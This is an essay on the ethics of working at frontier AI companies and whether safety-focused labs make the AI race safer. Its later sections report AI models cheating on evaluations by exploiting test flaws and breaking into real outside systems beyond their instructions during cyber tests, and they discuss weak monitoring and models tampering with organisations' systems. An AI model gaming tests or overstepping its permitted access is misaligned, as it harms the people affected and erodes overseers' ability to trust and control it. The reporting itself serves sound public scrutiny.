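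Safety researchers are the hardest to classify. Some of their work makes models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and so contributes to the project. Other work, such as finding out whether a model deceives its users, may give the company a reason to hold the model back. The same research can do both. Kutz's test depends on what the researcher is trying to do. She has joined the project of building the model if she aims to get it ready for release, but she is doing something rather different if she aims to discover the danger and make it known, even though the company pays her because it expects to benefit.

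### Safety staff and the company's good name

Critics say that safety staff help the company by their presence alone. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describes "ethics-washing", in which technology companies adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation while changing little about their conduct. He was writing mainly about published principles and advisory boards at companies such as Google and Microsoft, but he listed the founding of OpenAI among the industry's efforts to promote ethical AI. Applied to frontier companies today, the charge is that a respected safety team persuades governments to accept weaker rules and attracts idealistic engineers who would never work for a company that looked reckless.

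Some support for the part about engineers comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei's argument for a race to the top depends on recruits choosing a company for its responsible practices, and those recruits presumably include people who make the models more capable. The part about governments is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the safety team.

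Replaceability is a weaker defence for the best-known people when the objection is that they lend a company respectability, because the company can find another competent researcher but not another with the same reputation. Glover similarly said that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while most people attract little attention. Most safety staff therefore each lend the company very little respectability, while a few lend it a lot. Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith worried that outsiders might think he endorsed more than he did.

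Safety staff can also contribute more directly to a release. If a company's rules forbid it to release a model until its evaluators have reported, it cannot follow those rules and release the model without them. The evaluators as a group therefore have higher centrality than many of the people who trained the model. An individual evaluator may still be easy to replace, perhaps with someone more lenient. The difference she makes then depends on the cases in which she would object and her replacement would not. If there are no such cases, or if the company ignores her objections, her only contribution is to help meet the reporting requirement.

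The usual reply is that safety work also reduces harm. Lepora and Goodin's theory allows for this, because they think complicity can be the right choice on balance. They discuss the aid organisations that worked in the Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. Many of the people who had carried out the genocide lived there and used the aid to keep control of the other refugees. An organisation that stayed helped the killers but also kept innocent people alive. Lepora and Goodin point out that calling such help complicit doesn't settle how much blame it deserves. A safety researcher can likewise accept that her presence helps the company and argue that her work prevents more harm than it causes.

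That reply is good if the work prevents more harm and if, as Gardner would require, she took the job for that reason. It doesn't fully answer Kutz, because she is still a participant even if her reasons are good. But it suggests that she might owe public criticism of what she thinks is wrong, which would reduce the respectability she lends her employer. Samuel Marks did this when he wrote that researchers have only methods for nudging AI models towards better behaviour. A company that forbids its safety staff to say such things makes the critics' charge much more plausible.

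### Oskar Schindler

MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to a career because it does harm must be able to explain why Schindler acted well, which he expects to be extremely difficult. Theories of complicity can explain it without much difficulty. Schindler passes Gardner's test because he ran his munitions factories to save people whom the Nazis would otherwise have murdered. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, the wrong was as bad as any in history, but Schindler contributed less to it than another factory owner would have, and he hardly shared the regime's purposes once he was spending the profits to save lives.

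Schindler is hardest to defend under Kutz's principle, because he supplied the German army. But if he meant his factories to perform badly, he did not intend to do his part in the war, and so was not a participant in Kutz's sense. On Lawson's wider version he probably was a participant, and his admirers would have to say that he was right to take part. They could comfortably say so, because his case is a problem only for the view that nobody may ever take part in an evil enterprise, and the theories here don't require that view.

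MacAskill uses Schindler to show that working for an immoral organisation is not always immoral, but this defence doesn't extend easily to AI researchers.

A researcher at a frontier company would have trouble imitating Schindler's deliberate inefficiency. Glover imagined his weapons scientist working just hard enough to avoid dismissal, and warned that a man who lies all day at work may find it hard not to lie in the rest of his life. Secretly doing bad work on an AI model could also make the model more dangerous.

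Schindler knew whom he was saving, so he didn't have to rely on an estimate of the good he was doing. A safety researcher usually has only an estimate, often made by her or her employer, that her work slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe. The estimate may be correct, and a small reduction in that chance could be worth far more than the 1,200 lives Schindler saved.

Schindler also had no open way of opposing the enterprise. MacAskill says that Schindler would have been right to stay even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number of people, and most of us would agree. But an AI researcher can oppose the work openly by testifying to a legislature, organising her colleagues or working for an outside evaluator. Her staying may also weaken the opposition if the public takes it as a sign that the company is in good hands, whereas Schindler's staying did not make anyone less willing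 to fight Germany.

The AI employee who most resembles Schindler is probably a security engineer who protects a model from thieves, says openly that her company should not be building it, and would welcome a law that stopped the project. Unlike Schindler, she does her work well, but her part of the project is protective. The comparison does not fit a capabilities researcher who fears the same catastrophe and makes the next model as powerful as she can.

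## Integrity, clean hands and the charge of self-indulgence

A person can accept that taking a job at a frontier AI company would make nobody worse off and still feel that she can't do the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this feeling in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), a debate in which he argued against the theory.

Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George's health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is hurting the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would go to another young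 chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man wants George to have the job partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

The older chemist applies the less-careful-rival argument to a single post, saying that someone less careful will take it if George refuses. Williams assumes the chemist is right about the facts, so a utilitarian should find it obvious that George ought to accept, but Williams thinks he should refuse.

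### Whose project it is

Williams starts from the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Consequentialists cannot accept this idea, because if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this doctrine negative responsibility. On this view, if George refuses the job and his rival develops a deadlier weapon, George is responsible for the worse outcome.

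Williams thinks the distinction between acting and failing to act is too unclear to settle hard cases, so he relies instead on whose project an outcome comes from. Some projects are commitments around which people build their lives. If George refuses, the weapons come from his rival's project, whereas accepting would make weapons research his own daily work only because of what somebody else was going to do. Williams finds it absurd to expect a man to set aside a deep commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences. He calls this demand an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, meaning his wholeness.

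Williams treats the case of Jim differently. In a South American town, Jim meets an army captain who is about to have 20 villagers shot as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him, as an honoured guest's privilege, the chance to kill one villager and save the other 19. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all 20. Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot, and Williams remarks that the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative. Even so, Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should kill the one villager, and objects mainly to how easy the utilitarian finds the question.

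Williams doesn't fully explain why the cases differ. He asks how far Jim's objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the villagers are standing in front of him. The cases also differ because the villagers are begging Jim to accept, and because he would have to do one terrible thing, whereas George would have to go to work every morning and try to do his job well.

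An AI researcher who fears catastrophe faces a choice like George's, with a job offer, a keener rival and years of work ahead, but the stakes could be far higher than Jim's. If she were nearly certain that her presence would save many lives, Jim's case would be the better guide, but she can rarely be that certain. Williams accepted that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be.

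Williams also admitted that such examples leave things out. George's story arbitrarily restricts his options, while most AI researchers could find other work. Jim came upon the captain by accident, so nobody asks how he got there, but a founder who says the race leaves him no choice may have helped start it.

### What the objection claims

Philosophers still disagree about what Williams was arguing. Richard Hare read the cases of George and Jim as counterexamples meant to show that utilitarianism is false because it gives bad advice. That can't be the whole argument, since Williams thought the advice to Jim was probably good. Elizabeth Ashford thought his complaint was that utilitarianism demands too much, and replied that any plausible morality asks people to set their commitments aside in an emergency. If she is right and AI is an emergency, a researcher with rare safety skills can't refuse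 to use them just because the job would go against her commitments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) presents the objection as one about agency. Every decision is some particular person's decision, and a theory that treats people as interchangeable means of improving the world leaves out what it is to act. The entry denies that Williams thought utilitarians were wrong about both George and Jim. That is correct, but he did write that the utilitarian solution in George's case "would be wrong". So his argument is about how people should think about such choices and, in George's case, also about what George should do.

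On a more psychological reading, nobody can fully accept utilitarianism and still have commitments. Pomona College's course notes, *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), give the example of a father committed to looking after his own son, who may need less help than other children. If the father thought his commitments mattered no more than anyone else's, they wouldn't really be commitments. Marshall (2025) argues instead that utilitarianism cuts people off from their ethical judgements about their projects and relationships, rather than from their deepest desires.

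The same course notes raise what seems to be the most serious difficulty for using the objection in the AI dispute. Williams can tell George and Jim little more than to consult their commitments, and a utilitarian will ask whether those commitments are worth having. Some people have built their lives around creating superintelligence, and a ban would damage their integrity as much as a weapons job would damage George's. Others have spent a decade trying to make AI safe and would feel they were deserting that work if they turned down a job at Anthropic. Integrity can explain why one person is right to refuse, but it doesn't show that her colleagues should refuse too.

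### The charge of self-indulgence

George's critics can say that he puts keeping his hands clean ahead of the lives of the people his rival's weapons will kill. In 1973 Williams considered a version of this charge against Jim, that refusing to shoot would be squeamish. He replied that Jim's horror expresses his belief that shooting would be wrong, so it isn't just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against 20 lives. Calling him squeamish invites him to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, without giving him a new reason to do so.

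Williams gave a fuller answer in 1976, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He took up the charge, from a discussion by Jonathan Glover, that a person who refuses may have "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue". One way to avoid the charge is to doubt that the terrible act would have prevented anything worse. Williams called this a "cop-out" as a general answer, and assumed for the sake of argument that the act would work.

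For Williams, moral self-indulgence is a matter of motive. A generous man thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can have the same fault if they care more about being people who do good than about anyone they help. A founder who likes to think of himself as the responsible adult in the AI race is therefore as open to the charge as an engineer who likes to think of herself as pure.

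When George says that the weapons won't come about through him, he doesn't explain why he refuses. He might be afraid of being tainted, too proud to be pushed around, or horrified by what nerve gas does to people. According to Williams, integrity isn't his motive either. People show integrity by acting on what they care about most, and someone who makes integrity itself the aim has started thinking about herself. Williams admits that motives are hard to identify, even one's own. He treats a willingness to make a large sacrifice as some evidence against self-indulgence, though George's refusal would also hurt his wife and children.

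This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that all such refusals are selfish. But it doesn't show that George is right to refuse, and if his rival's weapons kill a thousand more people, George's good motives won't help them. Williams also argues that people can't have a deep aversion to making weapons and still make them whenever the benefits outweigh the harms. Anyone who wants there to be people with that aversion has to accept that they will sometimes refuse when refusing does more harm. This argument doesn't settle how much harm is worth accepting, and in the case of AI the harm could be enormous.

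### Right and still guilty

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in a 1973 essay on dirty hands that an act can be right and still leave the person who did it guilty. He imagines a politician who believes torture is always wrong but orders his forces to torture a captured rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the order may be right, but that a good politician would know he had done wrong in giving it.

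If Walzer is right, a researcher can believe she was right to join an AI company and still owe something to the people it endangers. People arguing about AI often assume instead that if joining is justified, there is nothing left to feel guilty about. But a founder could abuse Walzer's view by announcing that he feels terrible about the race while he carries on racing. He would give up nothing and might even look better for it. Walzer was troubled that politicians usually go unpunished for wrongs of this kind, and founders usually do too.

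Williams treated dirty hands separately from George's problem because politicians differ from private individuals in two ways. They act for citizens who expect results and can know roughly what achieving them involves, and they often work in areas such as international relations, where ordinary moral expectations are weaker. Founders of AI companies can perhaps appeal to something like the second difference when they talk about China, but citizens did not elect them to act on their behalf.

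Williams also wrote about a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art and whose choice only success could justify. Anthropic's "calculated bet" could be judged the same way, and its founders may be counting on that. But a founder who takes a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone will be able to point to his success nine times out of ten, even if he had no right to take the risk.

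### MacAskill's replies and Engels

MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks many people choosing a career are not like George. Some have deep moral commitments, but none against the industry that wants to hire them. Others are young and haven't formed deep commitments yet, and they will form them partly by choosing a career. This argument is plausible for a graduate who has barely thought about AI risk, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who already believes that her work could kill everyone and that nobody should be doing it.

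MacAskill also thinks people can misread their own commitments. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because such work usually makes climate change worse. But if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, doing so would better serve her deeper commitment. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working at his family's capitalist firm but did so to fund Karl Marx's research and printing costs. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing, and challenges anyone who objects to a career on integrity grounds to explain why Engels acted well.

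Williams's account can explain why Engels's job didn't compromise his integrity. His deepest commitment was to ending capitalism, not to keeping himself out of it, and the job served that commitment. George may be different. If all he wants is for fewer chemical weapons to exist, he is mistaken in thinking the job conflicts with his commitments, and he should take it. If he is committed to never making them himself, he hasn't made that mistake, though a utilitarian will think his commitment a bad one.

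Engels's example is a better defence of working at a bank and giving the money to AI safety than of taking a well-paid capabilities job to fund safety research. One more profitable firm did little to strengthen capitalism, whereas a capabilities researcher would be helping to build the thing she fears.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat found the thought of using his knowledge to make an atomic bomb "abhorrent", as he wrote in a 1985 essay quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He worked on one anyway because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a bomb, as he explained in a passage reproduced in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). He never meant his own side to use theirs. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from 1989, he said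 that fear of the Germans was his only reason for taking part.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944. That March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. Late that year he learned that Germany had no large bomb project, and he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that this news made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

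He left mostly because of his own part in the work, though he had joined for the sake of its effects. One physicist's departure was never likely to stop the bomb, and he couldn't use it to persuade his colleagues because security officers forbade him to explain it. He had agreed to do something he found abhorrent to prevent something worse, and once that danger had passed, he had no excuse for doing it.

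Rotblat therefore acted as a sincere believer in the less-careful-rival argument should. He had a particular rival in mind and left when that rival dropped out. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, he asked why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. AI researchers are unlikely to get such a clear signal, because their companies can nearly always find a careless rival if they look for one.

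The charge of self-indulgence doesn't fit Rotblat well. He moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He also wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, and a man guarding his image wouldn't choose to admit that.

### Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In the letter to colleagues that he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity" and hoped to take a poetry degree. Unlike Jacob Coxon seven months later, he didn't accuse the company of acting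 irresponsibly.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the footnotes and closing poem in Sharma's letter, and quoted an X user who thought the letter had "main character energy". The phrase is slang for moral self-indulgence. Sharma's wording left him open to that charge, because he made integrity an aim, which Williams warned against, and wrote a good deal about himself.

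But people usually write about themselves when they say goodbye to colleagues, and Sharma hadn't expected so many others to read the letter. He had also tried to change things from inside, by working on ways to make the company more transparent to its own staff. He said he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell which values he thought the company was setting aside or whether he was right, so they have little basis for calling him either vain or principled.

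Sharma's stated reason for leaving concerned his own role. He didn't argue that leaving would make AI safer, or that his work had done harm. He was proud of the work, which included building and deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Unlike Rotblat, who left a weapons project, Sharma left work meant to protect people, so a utilitarian would want to know who was going to take it over, which his letter didn't mention.

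## Have safety-minded companies made the race safer or faster?

In his thought experiment, Bernard Williams could stipulate that a keener chemist would take the weapons job if George refused it. The founders of AI companies have to show that, in the real world, having a careful company at the front lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that company's entry into the race raises it.

### A formula for founding a careful company

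Suppose that if the careful company never exists, some rival will lead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe will be *r*₁. If the careful company leads instead, the chance is *r*₂. Founding the company gives it a probability *q* of leading in the rival's place. It also speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time to make AI safe and adds *a* to the risk whoever leads. The total risk with the company is then *q* × *r*₂ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₁ + *a*. Subtracting *r*₁, the risk without it, gives the change in risk from founding it:

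*a* − *q*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of leading the race, and the risk of human extinction is 20% if its rival leads and 15% if it leads. Its chance of leading then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points (30% of 5). If founding the company also adds 2 points by speeding up the race, the risk rises by half a point overall. If it adds only 1 point, the risk falls by half a point. Half a point is 40 million lives on average. In this example, whether founding the company saves or loses those lives depends on a one-point difference in how much risk it adds by speeding up the race, which nobody has measured.

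A company is unlikely to lead unless it advances the frontier, so *a* and *q* tend to rise together. A company that stays a step behind might add 0.5 points and have a 5% chance of leading, worth 0.25 points, which would make things slightly worse. One that tries to lead might add 2 points and have a 50% chance of leading, worth 2.5 points, which would make things better. This is one way to make sense of Anthropic's change of position. In 2023 it held that a laboratory slightly behind the leader could do most of the useful research, but it has since moved to the front. If trying to lead added 3 points instead of 2, however, it would be worse than staying a step behind, and staying out would be best.

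The formula leaves out any effect on how rivals behave. Suppose the careful company has a 30% chance of leading, and its example would make a leading rival's AI safer by 1 point. That would be worth another 0.7 points, and an entrant that added 2 points would then lower the risk overall. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" relies on this effect, and some of the history supports it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

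A safety-minded company's influence on legislation could matter more than its influence on rivals, and it could help or harm safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a draft AI bill leaked from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### How much sooner

People who worried about safety did much to start the present AI boom. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large scale. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the bigger model as fast as possible but delay its release, which would lengthen its lead.

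The earlier models helped make the supercomputer possible. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI until researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. Microsoft then put in $1 billion.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. After OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't agree until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and frightened them into declaring a "code red". Researchers at Meta also asked for more resources, and their bosses refused. In China, companies such as Alibaba and Baidu treated large models as one project among many until ChatGPT showed that they could make money. Hao concludes that before ChatGPT,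 nobody besides OpenAI, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend without limit on larger models.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI made the boom happen sooner, but weak evidence about how much sooner. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and it had the chips and a head of research who wanted to scale up. It might have started the boom itself two years later, or five. But Dean's proposal was partly a response to GPT-3, so without OpenAI even he might not have wanted to build a giant model until later.

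Defenders of the founders can reasonably argue that speeding up AI by a year in 2020 matters less than losing a year just before superintelligence. If Amodei is right that even the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, building GPT-3 earlier did little harm to safety, and it gave researchers and governments something real to study sooner. But the early start also brought forward the investment and the competitors. ChatGPT led Google to merge its two AI laboratories and Meta to join a race it had sat out, and there is no sign that progress will slow before superintelligence to make up for the lost years.

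Anthropic didn't start the AI boom, since it kept the first version of Claude private in 2022, but it has pushed the frontier since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. Four months later, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Anthropic therefore probably brought this kind of ability forward by months rather than years. This estimate assumes OpenAI would have moved as fast without Anthropic to catch up with.

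Speeding up AI development may be getting riskier, because AI models now do some of the work of improving AI. By August, Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on an unreleased model, better than anything the company sold, to write software and generate training data. Anthropic treats progress at twice the pace it had before AI helped as a warning sign. It said in its August risk report that this hadn't happened, but that it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Suppose a year of lost preparation adds 1 point of risk. A company that brings AI forward by two years and has a 30% chance of leading would then need to be nearly 7 points safer than its rival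 to offset the added risk (2 ÷ 0.3).

### Rivals that train on the leader's outputs

A leading company also speeds up the companies behind it, because they can distil its models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

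Distillation complicates the argument of founders who justify racing by pointing to China. If a careful company releases the best model available, the rivals it fears get a better model to distill. But those rivals would have distilled OpenAI's models if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's contribution is at most the difference between its best model and the next best one available, and it is small whenever another American company is ahead.

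Secrecy reduces how much a company's research helps its competitors. When METR, the independent evaluator that Joe Benton joined, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, it saw a good deal of private evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That is a responsible reason if speed is the danger, but the redactions leave everyone else unable to check how fast the company is going.

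### How one more competitor affects everyone's caution

A new company can add to the risk without making AI arrive sooner, by making the other companies less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out when this happens in a simple mathematical game.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with an enmity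 of 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader's ability is 0.2 above the runner-up's. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up can win with 0.2, which gives it an average payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to overtake. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up would overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

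The leader in this example therefore accepts a 60% chance of disaster and would need a lead of 0.5 to take every precaution. If a new company enters 0.1 behind it, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the newcomer never wins.

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams and for three. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest. When μ is 5, ability matters far more than dropping precautions.

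| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Three teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Three teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's ability, not even its own** | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| **Only its own ability** | 56% | 63% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| **Everyone's ability** | 42% | 53% | 9.7% | 14% |

Adding a third team usually makes the race more dangerous. It helps only when each team knows just its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

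Frontier companies are closest to the version of Armstrong and colleagues' game in which every team knows the others' ability, because they can try one another's released models and compare scores on the same tests. In that version, another competitor always adds to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. Anthropic's founders instead added a competitor when they left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company.

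But the game can't show whether they were wrong to leave, because every team in it has the same enmity and follows the same incentives. It can't represent a company that takes more care than its place in the race would predict, which is what Anthropic's founders say they built. It also leaves out time, so a faster race doesn't cut into the time for safety research. It does add a second source of *a* to the formula. A founder has to be careful enough to make up both for the lost time and for the precautions that her rivals drop because she is close behind them.

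### Whether some companies are more careful

Nobody can measure *r*₁ or *r*₂ directly, so the available evidence about which companies are careful is indirect. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's own safety tests may mean only that the model learned to do well on them.

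One kind of evidence is how often models cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
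| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

These large differences probably have something to do with how companies train their models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. But more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and CyberScoop reports that the researchers attributed the behaviour to training techniques. This mildly supports the founders' argument, because if cheating simply came with ability, it would hardly matter which company led the race.

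The table offers less support for Anthropic. Its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's, so on this measure it would do no good by leading in OpenAI's place, though it might do a lot of good by leading in xAI's. The two Google models also differ almost as much as the best and worst models in the table, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. Anthropic already existed when all five models were made, and it may have affected its rivals' results. Rivals may have copied some of its methods, in which case the gap would have been wider without it. Or competition with Anthropic may have hurried xAI and Google into releasing models they would otherwise have fixed.

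In 2026, models from at least four companies broke into real outside systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part in the attack on Hugging Face. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

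Anthropic had four such incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. In separate tests by AISI, which had deliberately turned on internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to faulty set-ups, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

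So the companies that talk most about safety had the same kind of failure as the rest. Incident counts can't rank them, though, because the counts depend on how hard each company looked, and a company that never searched would have none to report. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four cases. It then widened the search to 481 million and found no others as serious. A company's response to an incident may reveal more. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, criticises OpenAI for apparently taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. Even so, nobody knows whether another company in Anthropic's or OpenAI's position would have had more break-ins or admitted to fewer.

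METR's review of Anthropic is the best outside assessment of a safety-minded company so far. In August 2026, because of the break-ins, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal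 report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked for no redactions.

If people are safe because today's models have limited ability, a careless company with the same models would be nearly as safe for now. Today's low risk is therefore little evidence that *r*₂ is below *r*₁. It isn't evidence against that either, because care would start to matter once models could do catastrophic damage. Jurkovic and colleagues also examined only Anthropic. METR had earlier studied the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

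Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In his view, Anthropic looks great to people who expect the problems of AI safety to be hard but solvable with its methods, but things look grim for everybody if the problems are much harder than that. In the formula, *r*₁ and *r*₂ would then both be high and close together, so even a company with an excellent chance of leading would do little good by leading.

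### Restraint that cost something

A company that is careful only when it has nothing to lose will behave like its rivals once the race gets close. So the most useful evidence comes from cases where a company lost money or competitive position by holding back.

Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in 2022 is probably the clearest case of a safety-minded company holding back, because it gave up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market. That appears to give the Anthropic founders' argument some support, but it is little evidence of how long the world would have waited if neither company had existed, because OpenAI was also set up by safety-minded founders, and some of Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 there. Outsiders also can't tell how much of Anthropic's delay was due to caution and how much to a young research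 company having no product ready to sell.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its competitors do, which makes it especially hard to keep in a race. Dropping it is consistent with the founders' argument that a company that holds back alone loses. It also means that a careful company's risk, *r*₂, can change. If pressure from rivals can remove a safeguard, *r*₂ moves closer to the rivals' risk, and the benefit of having the careful company in front shrinks. Still, a competitor in Anthropic's place might never have made the promise, and the change doesn't show whether the old rule would have required Anthropic to stop.

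OpenAI faced its first big test that summer. On 7 August it said that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios later wrote that this might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of such concerns (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

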